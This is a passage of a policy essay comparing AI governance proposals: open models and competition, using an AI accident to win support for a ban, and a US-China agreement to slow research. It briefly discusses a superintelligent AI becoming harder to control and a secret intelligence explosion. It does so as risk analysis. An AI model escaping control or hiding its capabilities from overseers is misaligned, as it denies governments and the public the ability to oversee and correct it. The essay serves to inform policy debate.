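Other policies are more likely to work if progress is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage competition and the release of open models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools and no company becomes too powerful. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing the policy cautiously and being ready to change course. Learning from accidents also makes more sense if progress is slow. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use a serious AI accident to win support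 for a ban on more dangerous research. Their plan requires an accident that is big enough to persuade people but small enough to survive, and enough time afterward to act.

The case for an international agreement to slow AI research depends much more on acceleration. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called for such an agreement in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes his co-author Thomas Larsen as wanting development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year. In their scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment.

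If an intelligence explosion is impossible, the two countries would get most of that decade without inspections, and they would be paying for inspections to prevent something that couldn't happen. The inspections might still build trust, but governments could do that more cheaply in other ways. If an explosion is possible, waiting for proof could leave no time to negotiate.

A sensible compromise is to negotiate the agreement now and impose the strictest limits only when clear signs of acceleration appear, such as AI systems doing most of the work on their own successors. Governments would need to see those signs in time to act. Both camps in the joint statement agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that companies should quickly publish what their latest systems can do. Those disclosure rules have to be in force before acceleration starts, so even people who think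 acceleration is unlikely have a reason to want them now.
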